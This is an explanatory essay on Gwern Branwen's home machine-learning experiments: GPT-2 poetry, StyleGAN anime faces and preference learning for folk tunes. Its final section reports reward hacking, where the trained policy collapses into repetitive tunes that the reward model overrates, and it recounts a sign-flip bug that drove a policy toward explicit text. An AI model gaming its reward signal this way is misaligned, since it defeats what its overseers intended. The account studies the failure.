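# Gwern Branwen's home replications of machine-learning methods on consumer hardware

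## Who is Gwern Branwen, and what did he try to reproduce at home?

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent writer who publishes long essays on artificial intelligence, psychology and statistics on his website, Gwern.net. In 2019 and early 2020 he ran machine-learning methods at home on two gaming graphics cards, using code that the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developer OpenAI had released. He wanted to generate pictures of anime characters, English verse, and music to his own taste. The first two projects worked and the third failed. In *Gwern*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the host counts him among the first people to foresee how much language models would improve with size. On his home page, Branwen lists his poetry and anime networks among the work readers know best.

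Branwen explains in *About This Website* that he writes for his future self, "who is intelligent and interested, but has forgotten", and that he keeps his pages as perpetual drafts, which he corrects and extends for years. So for his experiments, he posts the commands he typed, the data, the finished models and large dumps of output. He posts failures too. *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, his guide to the face experiments, includes a "graveyard" of images from networks that never worked. In *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, he describes failing to train a network on old Geocities web pages, for reasons he could not identify.

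All these projects train neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds in examples, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. To generate text, a program draws a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

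Training a large model from scratch takes more computing than most individuals can afford. Fine-tuning takes a model that somebody else has trained and trains it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The model's parameters already encode a good deal about English, so the new data only has to shift them towards, for example, verse. The usual unit of computing is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics card (GPU) running for one hour. A GPU-day is 24 GPU-hours.

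Gwern's experiments began around 2015, when he started training generative adversarial networks (GANs) on the faces of single anime characters. In a GAN, one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. His produced reddish blobs. Suspecting that he had too few pictures, he began to assemble a large tagged collection of illustrations from the image site Danbooru, the first version of which is dated 2017. Nvidia released the code for its StyleGAN design on 4 February 2019, and Gwern's first video of anime faces made with it is dated 11 February. That same month, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and released the smallest version. By 6 March Gwern had a version that wrote poetry. From November 2019 to January 2020 he tried unsuccessfully to use preference learning, which trains a model on human judgements of which output is better.

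### Two graphics cards

The cards were Nvidia 1080 Ti models with 11 gigabytes of memory each, and memory limited what he could attempt more than speed did. His tutorial *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* gives figures for the smallest GPT-2, which has about 117 million parameters that take up 0.48 gigabytes. The standard training procedure also stores three numbers for every parameter, which are the latest correction to it and a running mean and variance of the earlier corrections. This brings the total to about 2 gigabytes before any text goes in. The card must also keep the intermediate results of the calculation for each example until it has worked out the corrections. The memory this takes grows with the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, and Gwern could just fit a batch of two.

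By the same arithmetic, the next larger version, with 345 million parameters, needs nearly 6 gigabytes of memory before any training examples are loaded, and Gwern could not fit even one example. The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 gigabytes. His second card helped little because the fine-tuning code could not easily split a model's training between two cards. He considered using the computer's ordinary processor, which had access to plenty of memory, and estimated that training the 345-million version that way would take up to 84 days.

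The programmer nshepperd, whose fine-tuning code Gwern used, got around some of these limits by adding gradient checkpointing, which discards many intermediate results and recomputes them when the training needs them. This saves memory but makes training somewhat slower. Gwern used it to train the 345-million-parameter version in May 2019, one example at a time, over about a week. He still could not fine-tune the full model at home, so when he and a collaborator, Shawn Presser, fine-tuned it later that year, they used specialised chips that Google lent to researchers.

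Gwern treats his pages as perpetual drafts, which has left the tutorial inconsistent about the 774-million-parameter version. In the body he writes that he could not train it at all, but in a footnote he gives a change of a few lines that trains it on his two cards in batches of up to ten. Both statements were presumably true when he wrote them, but a reader has to work out which came later.

### Teaching GPT-2 to write verse

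The poetry experiment is the simplest of the three and shares most of the others' features. GPT-2 as released could continue a poem, but it tended to slide into prose, probably because verse made up a tiny share of the web pages OpenAI had trained it on. The natural remedy was to train it further on verse alone. OpenAI had published no code for this and declined to supply any when asked, so Gwern used nshepperd's.

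He used the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus, about three million lines (117 megabytes) that Allison Parrish had extracted from hundreds of out-of-copyright books. Each line was labeled with the number of the book it came from, but not with an author or title, and nothing marked where one poem ended and the next began. The corpus also included some text from prefaces and footnotes.

In the first run Gwern stripped out the book numbers and trained on the bare lines. He tracked the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. After about an hour the loss was 3.6, which corresponds to a typical *p* of about 3 per cent. Overnight it stalled at 2.5. Gwern decided that each update was changing the parameters too much, perhaps because a batch of two gives a noisy estimate of the right direction, so he cut the step size to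 a tenth and later reduced it further. The loss then fell to about 2, a typical *p* of 14 per cent. The run took 72 GPU-hours, and almost all of the improvement came in the first 16. Gwern took the long plateau as a sign that the model was too small to learn more from the corpus.

The second run added a way to control style, based on an idea Gwern had tried in 2015 with character-level networks. These predict text one letter at a time while keeping a compressed summary of what came before. A network trained on several authors at once tends to blend their styles. Gwern put the author's name in capitals at the start of each long line of text, so that typing "SHAKESPEARE" and a separator would produce text in Shakespeare's style. With about thirty books, one per author, the output often visibly resembled the named author's writing.

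The poetry corpus had no author names, so Gwern put a book number at the start of every line. GPT-2 can only use a limited window of recent text, and repeating the number keeps it in that window, which helps keep a long passage in one style. To imitate a particular poem, Gwern first entered it without a number, saw which number the model attached to its continuation, and then added that number to the prompt himself. This run started from the model he had already fine-tuned and took another 31 GPU-hours, bringing the total to a little over four GPU-days.

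Gwern judged the fine-tuned GPT-2 clearly better than his character-level networks. It sometimes rhymed, and it kept to a theme for what he calls "shockingly long passages". He thought the book numbers helped. His verdict is believable, but the comparison is uneven because the 2015 author experiment used mostly prose and GPT-2 had already been trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The gains over GPT-2 as released were more mixed. The fine-tuned model continued famous opening lines better but Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" far worse, because the corpus contains almost nothing after the early 1920s and the fine-tuning seems to have erased what the model had learned about free verse.

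Some of the best passages were copies. One sample reproduces the first twelve lines of Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard" almost word for word before diverging, and another contains 87 lines of Shelley's "To a Skylark". The corpus holds eight copies of the first poem and about twelve of the second. Gwern searched the corpus for phrases from the lines that follow the Gray and found that several were not in it, so the model was also composing. Readers can't tell from fluency alone whether the model copied or composed a given stanza.

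### Scott Alexander changes his mind

The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier tried the released GPT-2 on Alexander Pope and found that its output neither rhymed nor scanned. He concluded that a program that had never heard a sound could not, in principle, derive rhythm from "meaningless strings of letters". He retracted this on 14 March 2019 in *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry*, on Slate Star Codex: "I was wrong; it just didn't have enough training data." His main evidence was eleven lines of imitation Homer in what he considered perfect iambic pentameter.

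The samples support his view on metre, but less so on rhyme, which usually holds for a couplet or a few stanzas and then lapses. Gwern did not settle how the model rhymed at all. It may have memorised pairs such as "love" and "glove", or it may have inferred something about pronunciation from how word fragments occur together.

Alexander was puzzled by how each imitation of Pope deteriorates. It opens with two good lines, then loses its metre, then its grammar, and ends in invented words or repetitions like "as well as well as well". A commenter on Slate Star Codex suggested that errors compound, because a slightly faulty line becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and the next line strays further. Gwern blamed the corpus, where Pope appears in a scholarly edition full of title pages, Latin and notes.

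The book number Gwern used for these samples may also have pulled the model away from Pope, if it belonged to some other book or to none. His own search found Pope under 32190, but he used 38511, which he had built from three digits that kept turning up in the model's guesses. He reports no run with 32190, which might have helped distinguish between the explanations. A wrong number cannot fully explain the decay, because Alexander saw similar decay in the public version of GPT-2, which had no book numbers.

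Gwern made a similar but smaller slip with Shakespeare. Lines from both *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet* brought up the number 1006, and he wondered whether Shakespeare was distinctive enough for the model to recognise. The model then produced verse that mentions Dante and Beatrice, so the number more likely belongs to a translation of the *Divine Comedy*.

All of these verdicts rest on people's reading of the samples. Gwern picked about ten passages to print from the first hundred unprompted samples, and Alexander chose his favourites from a longer list. Gwern also published a thousand unselected samples from each model, so anyone can check how typical the good ones are. But nobody rated the poems blind, and the loss is a poor measure of their quality. Gwern noticed that later samples seemed better to him even though the loss had stopped changing. Alexander ran a small test on his readers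 by slipping nine lines of Tennyson's "Ulysses" in among the machine's work. He admitted that he would have taken several of Tennyson's phrases for a computer's mistakes if he hadn't known the source.

### Two meanings of replication

People use "replication" to mean two different things. One is repeating a lab's experiment as closely as possible to see whether the result is the same. Gwern's reading list on GPT-2, the *‘GPT-2’ directory*, includes several attempts at this. Aaron Gokaslan and a colleague named Cohen trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in 2019, and so did Connor Leahy. A later entry gives the price of a reproduction as $672, for 24 hours on a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Leahy's copy performed substantially worse than OpenAI's. Because OpenAI's model was available for comparison, the shortfall showed fairly clearly that his procedure differed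 from theirs in a way that mattered.

The other approach is to apply the released code, and often the released model, to new data. Most of Gwern's work is of this kind, and it usually has no published result to compare against. Nobody had reported, for example, what loss GPT-2 should reach on Victorian verse. A success still shows that the method works on material its inventors never tried. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the method may not suit the material, or the data may be dirty, the settings wrong, the hardware too limited or the code faulty.

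Gwern ran into nearly all of these in the poetry work. The loss stuck at 2.5 because of the settings. A library in OpenAI's code silently ignored misspelt options, which Gwern discovered only when he asked for a batch of 32 and the card didn't run out of memory as it should have. The early poems rambled at least partly because of the data. In October 2019 Presser restored approximate breaks between books and stanzas, and Gwern found the poems much better after retraining. In these cases he could change one thing and see the problem go away. For years he found no such fix for the anime faces, and he began to wonder whether the type of network that all his GANs shared was unable to learn drawings. In 2018 he got sharp anime faces from ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN and a network of that type, using more than six GPU-weeks of compute. This showed that the type could learn drawings.

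## How did he train a generator of anime faces on two gaming GPUs?

StyleGAN produced better anime faces for Gwern after one to three days of training than ProGAN had after more than three weeks.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns a vector *z* of random numbers into an image G(*z*). The discriminator takes an image *x* and outputs D(*x*), an estimate of the probability that *x* is a real training image. Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the discriminator to reduce −log D(*x*) − log(1 − D(G(*z*))), which is small when real images score near 1 and generated images near 0. The second holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator to reduce −log D(G(*z*)), so that its images score higher. The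 generator never receives a real image and learns only which changes to its own images would raise their score.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, treats GAN training as a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem, because each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the pictures are getting better, since the generator's loss can also fall when the discriminator gets worse.

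### The GANs that failed

The early runs that ended in reddish blobs used a design called DCGAN and 5,000 to 10,000 faces per character. Gwern often chose Asuka Souryuu Langley from *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, because her blonde-red hair, blue eyes and red hair ornaments made it easy to see whether a blur was turning into a face. Once he had the Danbooru collection, he tried about ten other designs. A typical run diverged after a day or two, or collapsed into producing the same few faces. Stable runs stopped improving while the faces were still fuzzy, often with mismatched eyes, though each eye was a plausible colour. The better designs produced fuzzy faces 128 pixels wide.

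Two promising designs, Glow and BigGAN, needed too much computing time for Gwern to try properly. Glow's published results had taken more than 40 GPU-weeks, and he estimated that a 512-pixel BigGAN would need far more than eight GPU-months. Another project, Make Girls.moe, had produced recognisable faces in 2017 from 42,000 pieces of professional game art, but Gwern thought such uniform pictures made the problem too easy.

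His theory is that drawings are hard for GANs because the networks rely on texture, and drawings have little of it. In all his runs, sharp lines and flat areas of colour appeared only late, after blurry textures had formed. Other researchers had found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. He never tested the theory on a GAN, which would have meant training on many copies of each drawing with the same shapes but different textures.

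### What StyleGAN changed

In ProGAN and most earlier GANs, the random vector *z* enters only at the generator's first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced a generator that starts instead from a 4×4 grid, which is learned in training and is the same for every image, and enlarges it step by step to the full image. A separate eight-layer network converts *z* into another vector of 512 numbers, *w*, which controls every layer of the generator.

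The control works through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN. Each layer holds many feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image some learned feature appears. AdaIN replaces each value *x* in a map with *a*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *b*, where *μ* and *σ* are the map's own mean and standard deviation. The numbers *a* and *b*, called the "style", come from *w*. Styles at the coarsest resolutions set the pose, face shape and general hairstyle, and styles at the finest set mainly the colours. The generator also receives fresh random noise for each pixel at every layer, which determines details such as the position of individual hairs. Gwern's guide treats the style and the noise as one input, "style noise", although they are separate and have different effects.

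Gwern credits this new architecture for his success, but Nvidia's measurements on photographs suggest that it was only part of the reason. Karras and colleagues scored each version of their generator by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from a network trained to classify photographs; lower scores are better. ProGAN scored 8.04 on their new face dataset and the finished StyleGAN scored 4.40, but about three quarters of that improvement came from longer training, a different loss and other tuning, before they added styles or noise. Nobody ran the same breakdown on anime. Gwern's comparison with ProGAN also involves models trained on different datasets, since he had only had the GPU time to train ProGAN on single characters.

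### Preparing the pictures

Gwern found preparing the data the hardest part. He began with all of Danbooru2017 and cropped out the faces with a detector made for anime, since ordinary face detectors don't work on drawings. About 90 per cent of the crops were excellent, 5 per cent were tiny or badly drawn faces, and 5 per cent were other things, such as elbows and armpits. He removed most of the bad crops by requiring faces to be at least 250 pixels across.

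He then deleted exact duplicates, very small files, and any image with fewer than 257 distinct colours, a rough test for greyscale. Greyscale pictures had seemed to destabilise his earliest GANs, and although other people later found that StyleGAN could handle them, he did not want to risk a month-long run to check. Next he doubled the size of small faces with waifu2x, a neural network for enlarging anime art, which took one to ten seconds per image. He converted everything to 512×512 JPEG files in one colour format, padded with black where necessary, because a single image one pixel too wide could crash the run. Nvidia's code also stores each picture uncompressed at every resolution, which expanded one of his later datasets from 16 gigabytes to 296.

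This left him with 218,794 faces.

### Training and its cost

Each card could hold four images at 512 pixels, so Gwern trained in batches of eight, where Nvidia had used 32 on eight cards. As with the poems, he paired small batches with smaller updates, halving the learning rate from Nvidia's 0.003 to 0.0015. He advises lowering it again once the faces look good. For a while he had been changing the learning rate in one file while another file overrode it, which led him to believe that both ProGAN and StyleGAN were remarkably insensitive to it.

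The program also crashed at random and had no setting for resuming from the latest saved copy. He once lost six GPU-days by restarting from a copy that was three days old. nshepperd wrote a patch that finds the newest copy, and Gwern put the program in a loop that restarted it after every crash.

By 8 March 2019 the model had trained on about 21 million images, with each face repeated roughly a hundred times. This took about 38 GPU-days, or 19 days with both cards running. The faces were already good after 48 GPU-hours, a single day on his machine. The remaining training mostly improved the shoulders and backgrounds, which vary more than faces and which the cropping often cuts off. Nvidia's model of human faces trained on 25 million images at 1,024 pixels. That took about a week on eight V100 data-centre cards, or some 1,300 GPU-hours compared with Gwern's 900.

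Nvidia estimated that training with its code on a single card would take 988 GPU-hours at 1,024 pixels and 597 at 512. Gwern priced these at $320 and $194 on Amazon's cloud in March 2019 and calls the figures a worst case, but they are probably too low for the full training schedule. His price is for half of a K80, an older card that he elsewhere describes as far slower, while Nvidia's hours appear to be V100 hours, since its estimate for eight cards matches the week that Karras and colleagues report. A K80 would have needed many more hours. Anyone content with the quality he had after 48 GPU-hours could spend much less than the full schedule costs.

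Developing StyleGAN2, the second version of the design, took far more computing than training a model with it. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) puts the whole project at about 51 years of computing on one GPU. Training the final face model used about half a per cent of the project's electricity.

### One character, and a website

Gwern could train further models quickly by starting from one he had already trained. He had 3,900 pictures of Holo, a character from *Spice and Wolf*, which he increased to 12,600 by adding altered copies. Weeks of ProGAN training on these faces had produced a network that largely memorised them. When he instead started from the anime face model as it stood on 9 February, every face was recognisably Holo within a few hundred iterations. The training took about four GPU-hours. He had to start it at full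 resolution, although StyleGAN normally begins at low resolution and adds layers as it goes. When he started from the beginning of that schedule, the existing model seemed to have no effect, probably because the program overwrote each layer as it added it.

Gwern picked about 100 of the best Holo faces from 2,000, trimmed the sides to hide background flaws, and posted them to a Reddit forum for fans of the series without saying where they came from. They received 248 net votes. One commenter suspected that a machine had made them, and the others praised the pictures or accepted them without question. Gwern concluded that, with moderate curation, the faces could pass a simple artistic Turing test. This is a generous reading, since he showed only the best 5 per cent and nobody had asked the readers to look for fakes.

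In February 2019 he also set up a public website, which he describes in *This Waifu Does Not Exist*. "Waifu" is fan slang for a beloved female character. Every 15 seconds, the site shows one of 100,000 pre-generated faces next to an unrelated snippet of anime plot generated by the smallest GPT-2 model. It drew more than 700,000 visitors within days, many from China, and 1,161,978 by 20 July. Because the site only serves stored files, hosting cost just $98 in the first month. The first version was almost unusable on smartphones, and about 460,000 people visited before Gwern noticed the problem himself.

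Gwern made most of the site's first faces with StyleGAN's *ψ* setting at 0.7, which gives less variety but fewer failures than the model's unadjusted output. The setting pulls each *w* towards the average *w̄* by replacing it with *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*). At *ψ* = 0, every picture is the same brown-haired schoolgirl, while at 1.2 the faces are very varied and often badly distorted.

### What he learned, and what he only suspected

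Gwern's firmest advice is to clean the data. His main example is a rival site, This Furson​a Does Not Exist, which shows portraits of furries, animal characters with human features. Its maker, Arfa, aligned the faces and filtered heavily, which left only 50,000 images. Gwern considers the results much better than those of a later model trained on 300,000 of his anime portraits. But Arfa also trained for longer, on a cluster of Google's chips, and on a different subject. Gwern acknowledges the longer training but still attributes most of the difference to cleaning. He may be right, but nobody trained the same network on cleaned and uncleaned versions of one dataset.

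Nvidia did settle the cause of another problem by experiment. StyleGAN's pictures often contain blobs that look like water droplets. Gwern watched them drift in training videos and turn into eyes, hair or glasses, and he guessed that they were an early stage of new features. Karras and colleagues traced them to AdaIN, which divides each feature map by its own standard deviation and so erases how strong that map was relative to the others. They proposed that the generator gets around this by placing one very high spike in a map. The spike dominates the standard deviation, so its height sets the scale of everything else. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were severely corrupted. When the researchers removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the blobs to the architecture,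 which it found to promote selective growth in the strength of some internal signals. Gwern had been right that the blobs pointed to a weakness in StyleGAN, but at home he could only lower the learning rate and hope that they settled somewhere inconspicuous.

He also saw fine cracks spread over skin and areas of flat colour late in training, especially with small datasets. He suspects that the generator was memorising noise in the pictures.

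Because the discriminator scores images as real or fake, Gwern ran it over his training data to find bad crops. The lowest-scoring images were often the worst, and deleting them seemed to improve his models. But many of the highest-scoring ones were also anomalous or poor, and he came to suspect that the discriminator was memorising particular training images rather than measuring quality. He cites the BigGAN paper, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), whose discriminator classified 98 per cent of its training images correctly but only 50 to 55 per cent of images it had not trained on.

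That result was measured, but on a different network and on photographs. Gwern does not report an equivalent test of his own discriminator, though that test would have needed only some faces held back from training. He also offers an explanation of the odd rankings that does not require memorisation. Some faulty crops show a whole body, which a generator that makes only faces never produces, so a body is a reliable sign that an image is real.

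He went further and proposed that GANs work because of this memorisation, which would push the generator away from copying any real picture. Papers from 2020 that he discusses found that discriminators get steadily worse on unseen images during training, and that reducing this effect improves results. These findings support the claim that discriminators memorise, but count against the idea that GANs benefit from it. Gwern revised his page accordingly. He also wondered whether the reward models used in preference learning memorise in the same way.

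Most of these judgements rest on looking at samples, because Gwern switched off FID. It took time to compute, and he saw no reason why features learned from photographs should measure the quality of drawings. A version better suited to anime would have needed a good anime-tagging network, which he could not find in early 2019. Karras and colleagues partly support him, since they show sets of pictures with identical FID and visibly different quality. But without FID he had no number for comparing his runs with each other or with anyone else's. Even an imperfect score would have helped him check his impression that a changed setting had improved the faces.

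### Where two cards were not enough

In spring 2019 Gwern retrained the model on wider crops that included the whole head. He expected this to take a week or two but gave up after almost two months. The results were better, but less impressive than he had hoped. Whole illustrations were much harder. nshepperd trained a model on them for three to five weeks with one card and got recognisable figures with hardly any detail.

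More computing power alone did not solve this. Gwern and his collaborators used chips that Google lent them to train StyleGAN2 on whole anime pictures and on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. The textures were good, but figures had too many heads or heads detached from their bodies. The group concluded that StyleGAN was fundamentally limited. Then one of them, Aydao, more than doubled the size of the network and switched off several constraints that help with faces but limit the model on more varied pictures. His version learned whole illustrations well, and Gwern now thinks those constraints caused most of the problem.

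Aydao's run used about four million images and took a month or two, with interruptions, on a TPUv3-32 pod, a cluster of these borrowed chips. Quality was poor for the first two million iterations and then rose steadily until about four million. On a home machine, someone would have had to keep training for a very long time before the pictures improved.

Generating 1.8 million pictures with the finished model cost $95 on one rented card, according to near.blog's *This Anime Does Not Exist*, an account by the person who built a website for Aydao's pictures. The site opened on 19 January 2021 and served more than 100 million requests on its first day. Its builder expected other work to surpass the pictures by the end of the year. Gwern's guide lists StyleGAN2 as obsolete for anime as of 2022, and names NovelAI, Waifu-Diffusion, Holara, niji journey and Pony Diffusion v6 XL among the alternatives.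 The field had moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, and need no discriminator.

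## What happened when he trained GPT-2 on his own musical preferences?

Gwern's poems and faces came from models trained to imitate their data, including its dull verses and clumsy drawings. In September 2019 OpenAI released code for preference learning, which steers a model towards the outputs that people prefer. Gwern spent that winter trying to make GPT-2 write folk tunes that he would enjoy more. After about 23 rounds of training and more than 40 hours of listening, the resulting model did no better in a blind test than the one he started with.

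### OpenAI's method

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first had GPT-2 write four continuations of the same passage, then had a person pick the best one. They asked for choices because people had found it hard to give consistent ratings on a scale.

The next step is to train a reward model. This is a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, *r*, for a whole text. If a person compares two texts, A and B, the model's predicted probability that they prefer A is

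P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of one point gives 73 per cent, and a gap of three gives 95 per cent. Training reduces −log P for the choices people made. With four options, the denominator has four terms. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the original GPT-2's outputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

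The model to be improved, called the policy, also starts as a copy of GPT-2. It writes texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy. PPO compares each text's score with a running prediction of the policy's score. It makes the choices in better-than-expected texts more probable and those in worse ones less probable, and it limits the size of each update. No person takes part in this step, so the policy can train on two million texts although people have judged only a few thousand.

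The weakness is that the reward model has learned only from ordinary GPT-2 output, and its scores may mean little for anything else. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

R = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the policy would write this text, and ρ is the probability that the original model would. The average log ratio over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the deduction is called a KL penalty. If the log ratio is 25, the policy is about 72 billion times as likely as the original to write the text. The deduction is then 0.5 with β at 0.02 and 3.75 with β at 0.15, which is enough to cancel a score nearly four standard deviations above average.

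When the researchers left the penalty out, a policy trained to continue stories cheerfully produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

β can also adjust itself during training. It rises when the average log ratio is above a chosen target and falls when it is below, by at most 2 per cent per batch in the paper's version.

Finally, people can judge the new policy's outputs, and the process repeats with a retrained reward model. OpenAI did this continuously for its summarisation tasks and found it hard to debug. The paper recommends working in batches instead, which is essentially what Gwern did. The released code covered only a single pass with the smallest GPT-2, so he had to organise the rounds himself.

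### From poems to folk tunes

Gwern first tried preference learning on poetry, and a note in his settings file gives 5,306 ratings for poems. But the method seemed to help music more than poetry, so he concentrated on music.

He already had a suitable model, which he describes in *GPT-2 Folk Music*. It writes tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text format that uses letters for notes, numbers for their lengths and vertical strokes for bar lines. GPT-2 processes text in fragments called tokens and can take in up to 1,024 at once. Almost every ABC tune fits within that limit, so the model can refer back to the opening of a tune while writing its end. A recording of the same music would take hundreds of thousands of symbols or more.

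The researcher Bob Sturm had generated Irish tunes in this format in 2015 and 2016 with an older type of network. Gwern fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 for a few days on Sturm's data, 48,064 tunes from the folk-music site The Session. Sturm reviewed five of the results and found two plausible. All the titles were copies, but he found little plagiarism in the tunes themselves. Gwern later got the loss below 0.09, but much of the output then overlapped with The Session, so he went back to a version with a loss of about 0.13.

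When Gwern began rating this model's tunes, many contained stray spaces that broke the notation. He refused to pick a broken tune, even one that would otherwise have sounded good, to avoid reinforcing the error, but hundreds of ratings made no difference. Shawn Presser suspected that GPT-2's tokens, designed for English, made it hard for the model to place spaces correctly. If so, no number of ratings would have fixed the problem. ABC turned out not to need spaces, so Gwern deleted them all from the training data and retrained the model, and the errors went away.

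### Fitting the method onto two cards

OpenAI had written its code for much larger machines. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that the original settings run only on eight V100 cards with 32 gigabytes each. The code splits one large batch across the eight cards and cannot process it in smaller portions, so Gwern had to shrink the batches. He also made many other changes. His published patch, *Preference learning for ABC music generation* (gwern, 2019), records the settings as of 22 December.

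| Setting | OpenAI's released code | Gwern's version |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 8 V100s | 2 1080 Tis |
| Reward-model batch | 32 | 10 |
| PPO batch | 512 | 18 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Starting β | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Target for average log ratio | 6 | 25 |
| Length of output, in tokens | 24 | 256 |
| Judgement | best of four | better of two |

The smaller reward-model batch was probably harmless, since Ziegler and colleagues used a batch of 8 for their own style tasks. The smaller PPO batch is more worrying, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A batch of 18 therefore gives an estimate of the right direction for each update that is about five times as noisy as one from a batch of 512. Gwern compensated by taking smaller steps, as he had with the poems and faces.

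Gwern's new KL target was stricter per token than OpenAI's, at about 0.1 compared with 0.25. His total target was higher, 25 instead of 6, but the log ratio adds up over the whole output, and his outputs were more than ten times as long. However, his starting β was much weaker, and because β adjusts slowly, the policy could drift a long way before the penalty became strong enough to restrain it.

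The longer outputs also caused a mismatch between sampling and training. In the patch, the sampling script generates 1,024 tokens, while the policy generates exactly 256 during training. During PPO training, the reward model therefore scored only the opening of a long tune. After a short tune, the policy kept generating until it reached 256 tokens, so the score also covered whatever followed the tune.

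### The missing full stop

OpenAI's code included a rule that made sense only for prose. To get continuations that ended at a sentence, it checked for a full stop between the 16th and the 24th token and gave any text without one a fixed score of −1, whatever the reward model's output. Tunes in ABC rarely contain full stops, and Gwern eventually discovered that all his samples were scoring −1. While the rule was in place, the reward gave PPO no way to distinguish good tunes from bad ones, and only the KL penalty still varied. The ratings he had collected remained usable, because the rule applied only during policy training.

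The patch bypasses the rule but keeps a related step that discards everything after the first full stop beyond the 16th token. ABC uses full stops for staccato notes, and some titles contain abbreviations, so PPO may still have scored shortened versions of a few tunes.

OpenAI's own team had a stranger bug, in which a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

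### Every run found another bad tune

In each round, Gwern listened to pairs of tunes and chose the better one, or called a tie. He then retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far and used it to train a policy, which generated the tunes for the next round. By the end he had 7,429 ratings of his own. He made somewhat fewer judgements than that, because each tie was counted twice, once as a win for each tune. His script also added ratings automatically when a tune was too broken to play, which brought the total to 25,508.

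The policy kept diverging. A run would improve for a while and then settle on some short pattern, repeated to the end of the tune. An invented example in ABC would be:

```
X:1
T:Reel
K:G
|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|GBGB|
```

The reward model scored such tunes highly. Gwern rated them down and retrained it, and the next run produced a different pattern that scored just as well. He blacklisted the patterns he knew about and restored the stronger KL penalty, but neither stopped the cycle.

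In a comment on nostalgebraist's later blog post *on learning to summarize*, Gwern recalls deliberately letting the KL divergence go high so that the policy would produce extreme examples for him to label. He hoped these examples would help correct the reward model's errors, but the policy "would just find similar and only slightly different examples."

This is reward-model exploitation. PPO searches for whatever scores highest, so if the reward model overrates even a few kinds of bad tune, PPO will tend to produce them. Each correction covers one pattern and others similar to it, and there are a great many short patterns to repeat. The reward model could not simply have learned to penalize repetition, because folk tunes repeat their themes, and Gwern considered GPT-2's ability to do this one of its main advantages over the older networks.

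The KL penalty may also be poorly suited to preventing this failure. Once a text has repeated the same bar several times, an ordinary language model gives another repetition a high probability. The original GPT-2 would therefore give most of a collapsed tune a high probability, so the log ratio would grow only while the pattern was getting started, and the penalty would stay small. Measuring the log ratio token by token on a few collapsed tunes would show whether this happened.

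This kind of collapse also happens with other models and on larger machines. Wu, Brade and colleagues report in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* that reinforcement learning alone gave an AI accompanist good harmony but little variety.

### The blind test

To test whether the training had helped, Gwern compared tunes from the trained model and the original model blind. He preferred the trained model's tune in 93 of 210 comparisons, which is 44 per cent, though his write-up gives it as 46 per cent.

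The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 38 to 51 per cent. A clear improvement is therefore unlikely, since a clearly better model would have won well over half the time. The training may have made the tunes slightly worse or made no difference. A fully collapsed model would presumably have lost almost every time, so the one he tested was probably still producing reasonably normal tunes.

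Having a single judge is less of a problem here than in most tests of music, where it would be a serious flaw. The aim was to please Gwern, and he was best placed to decide whether it had worked. The result doesn't show whether other listeners would have preferred either model.

### His explanations

Gwern mainly suspected that he had too few ratings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that 5,000 were enough for simple changes of style, but each of those ratings picked the best of four texts, which amounts to three pairwise results, or 15,000 in all. OpenAI's labellers were also judging a sentence or so for one quality, such as cheerfulness, while Gwern was judging whole tunes on everything that makes music enjoyable.

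He also thought he had been comparing the wrong tunes. OpenAI's labellers saw four continuations of one passage, so the options differed only in what the model had added. Gwern's tunes shared nothing except the "X:" that begins every ABC file. When he preferred a slow waltz to a jig, the reward model's training data didn't indicate whether the reason was the metre, the key, the melody or one ugly bar near the end. Comparing tunes with the same first few bars would have narrowed down the possible reasons.

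A third explanation is that his settings were poor. He had changed many of them at once, and he could not try many combinations at this scale.

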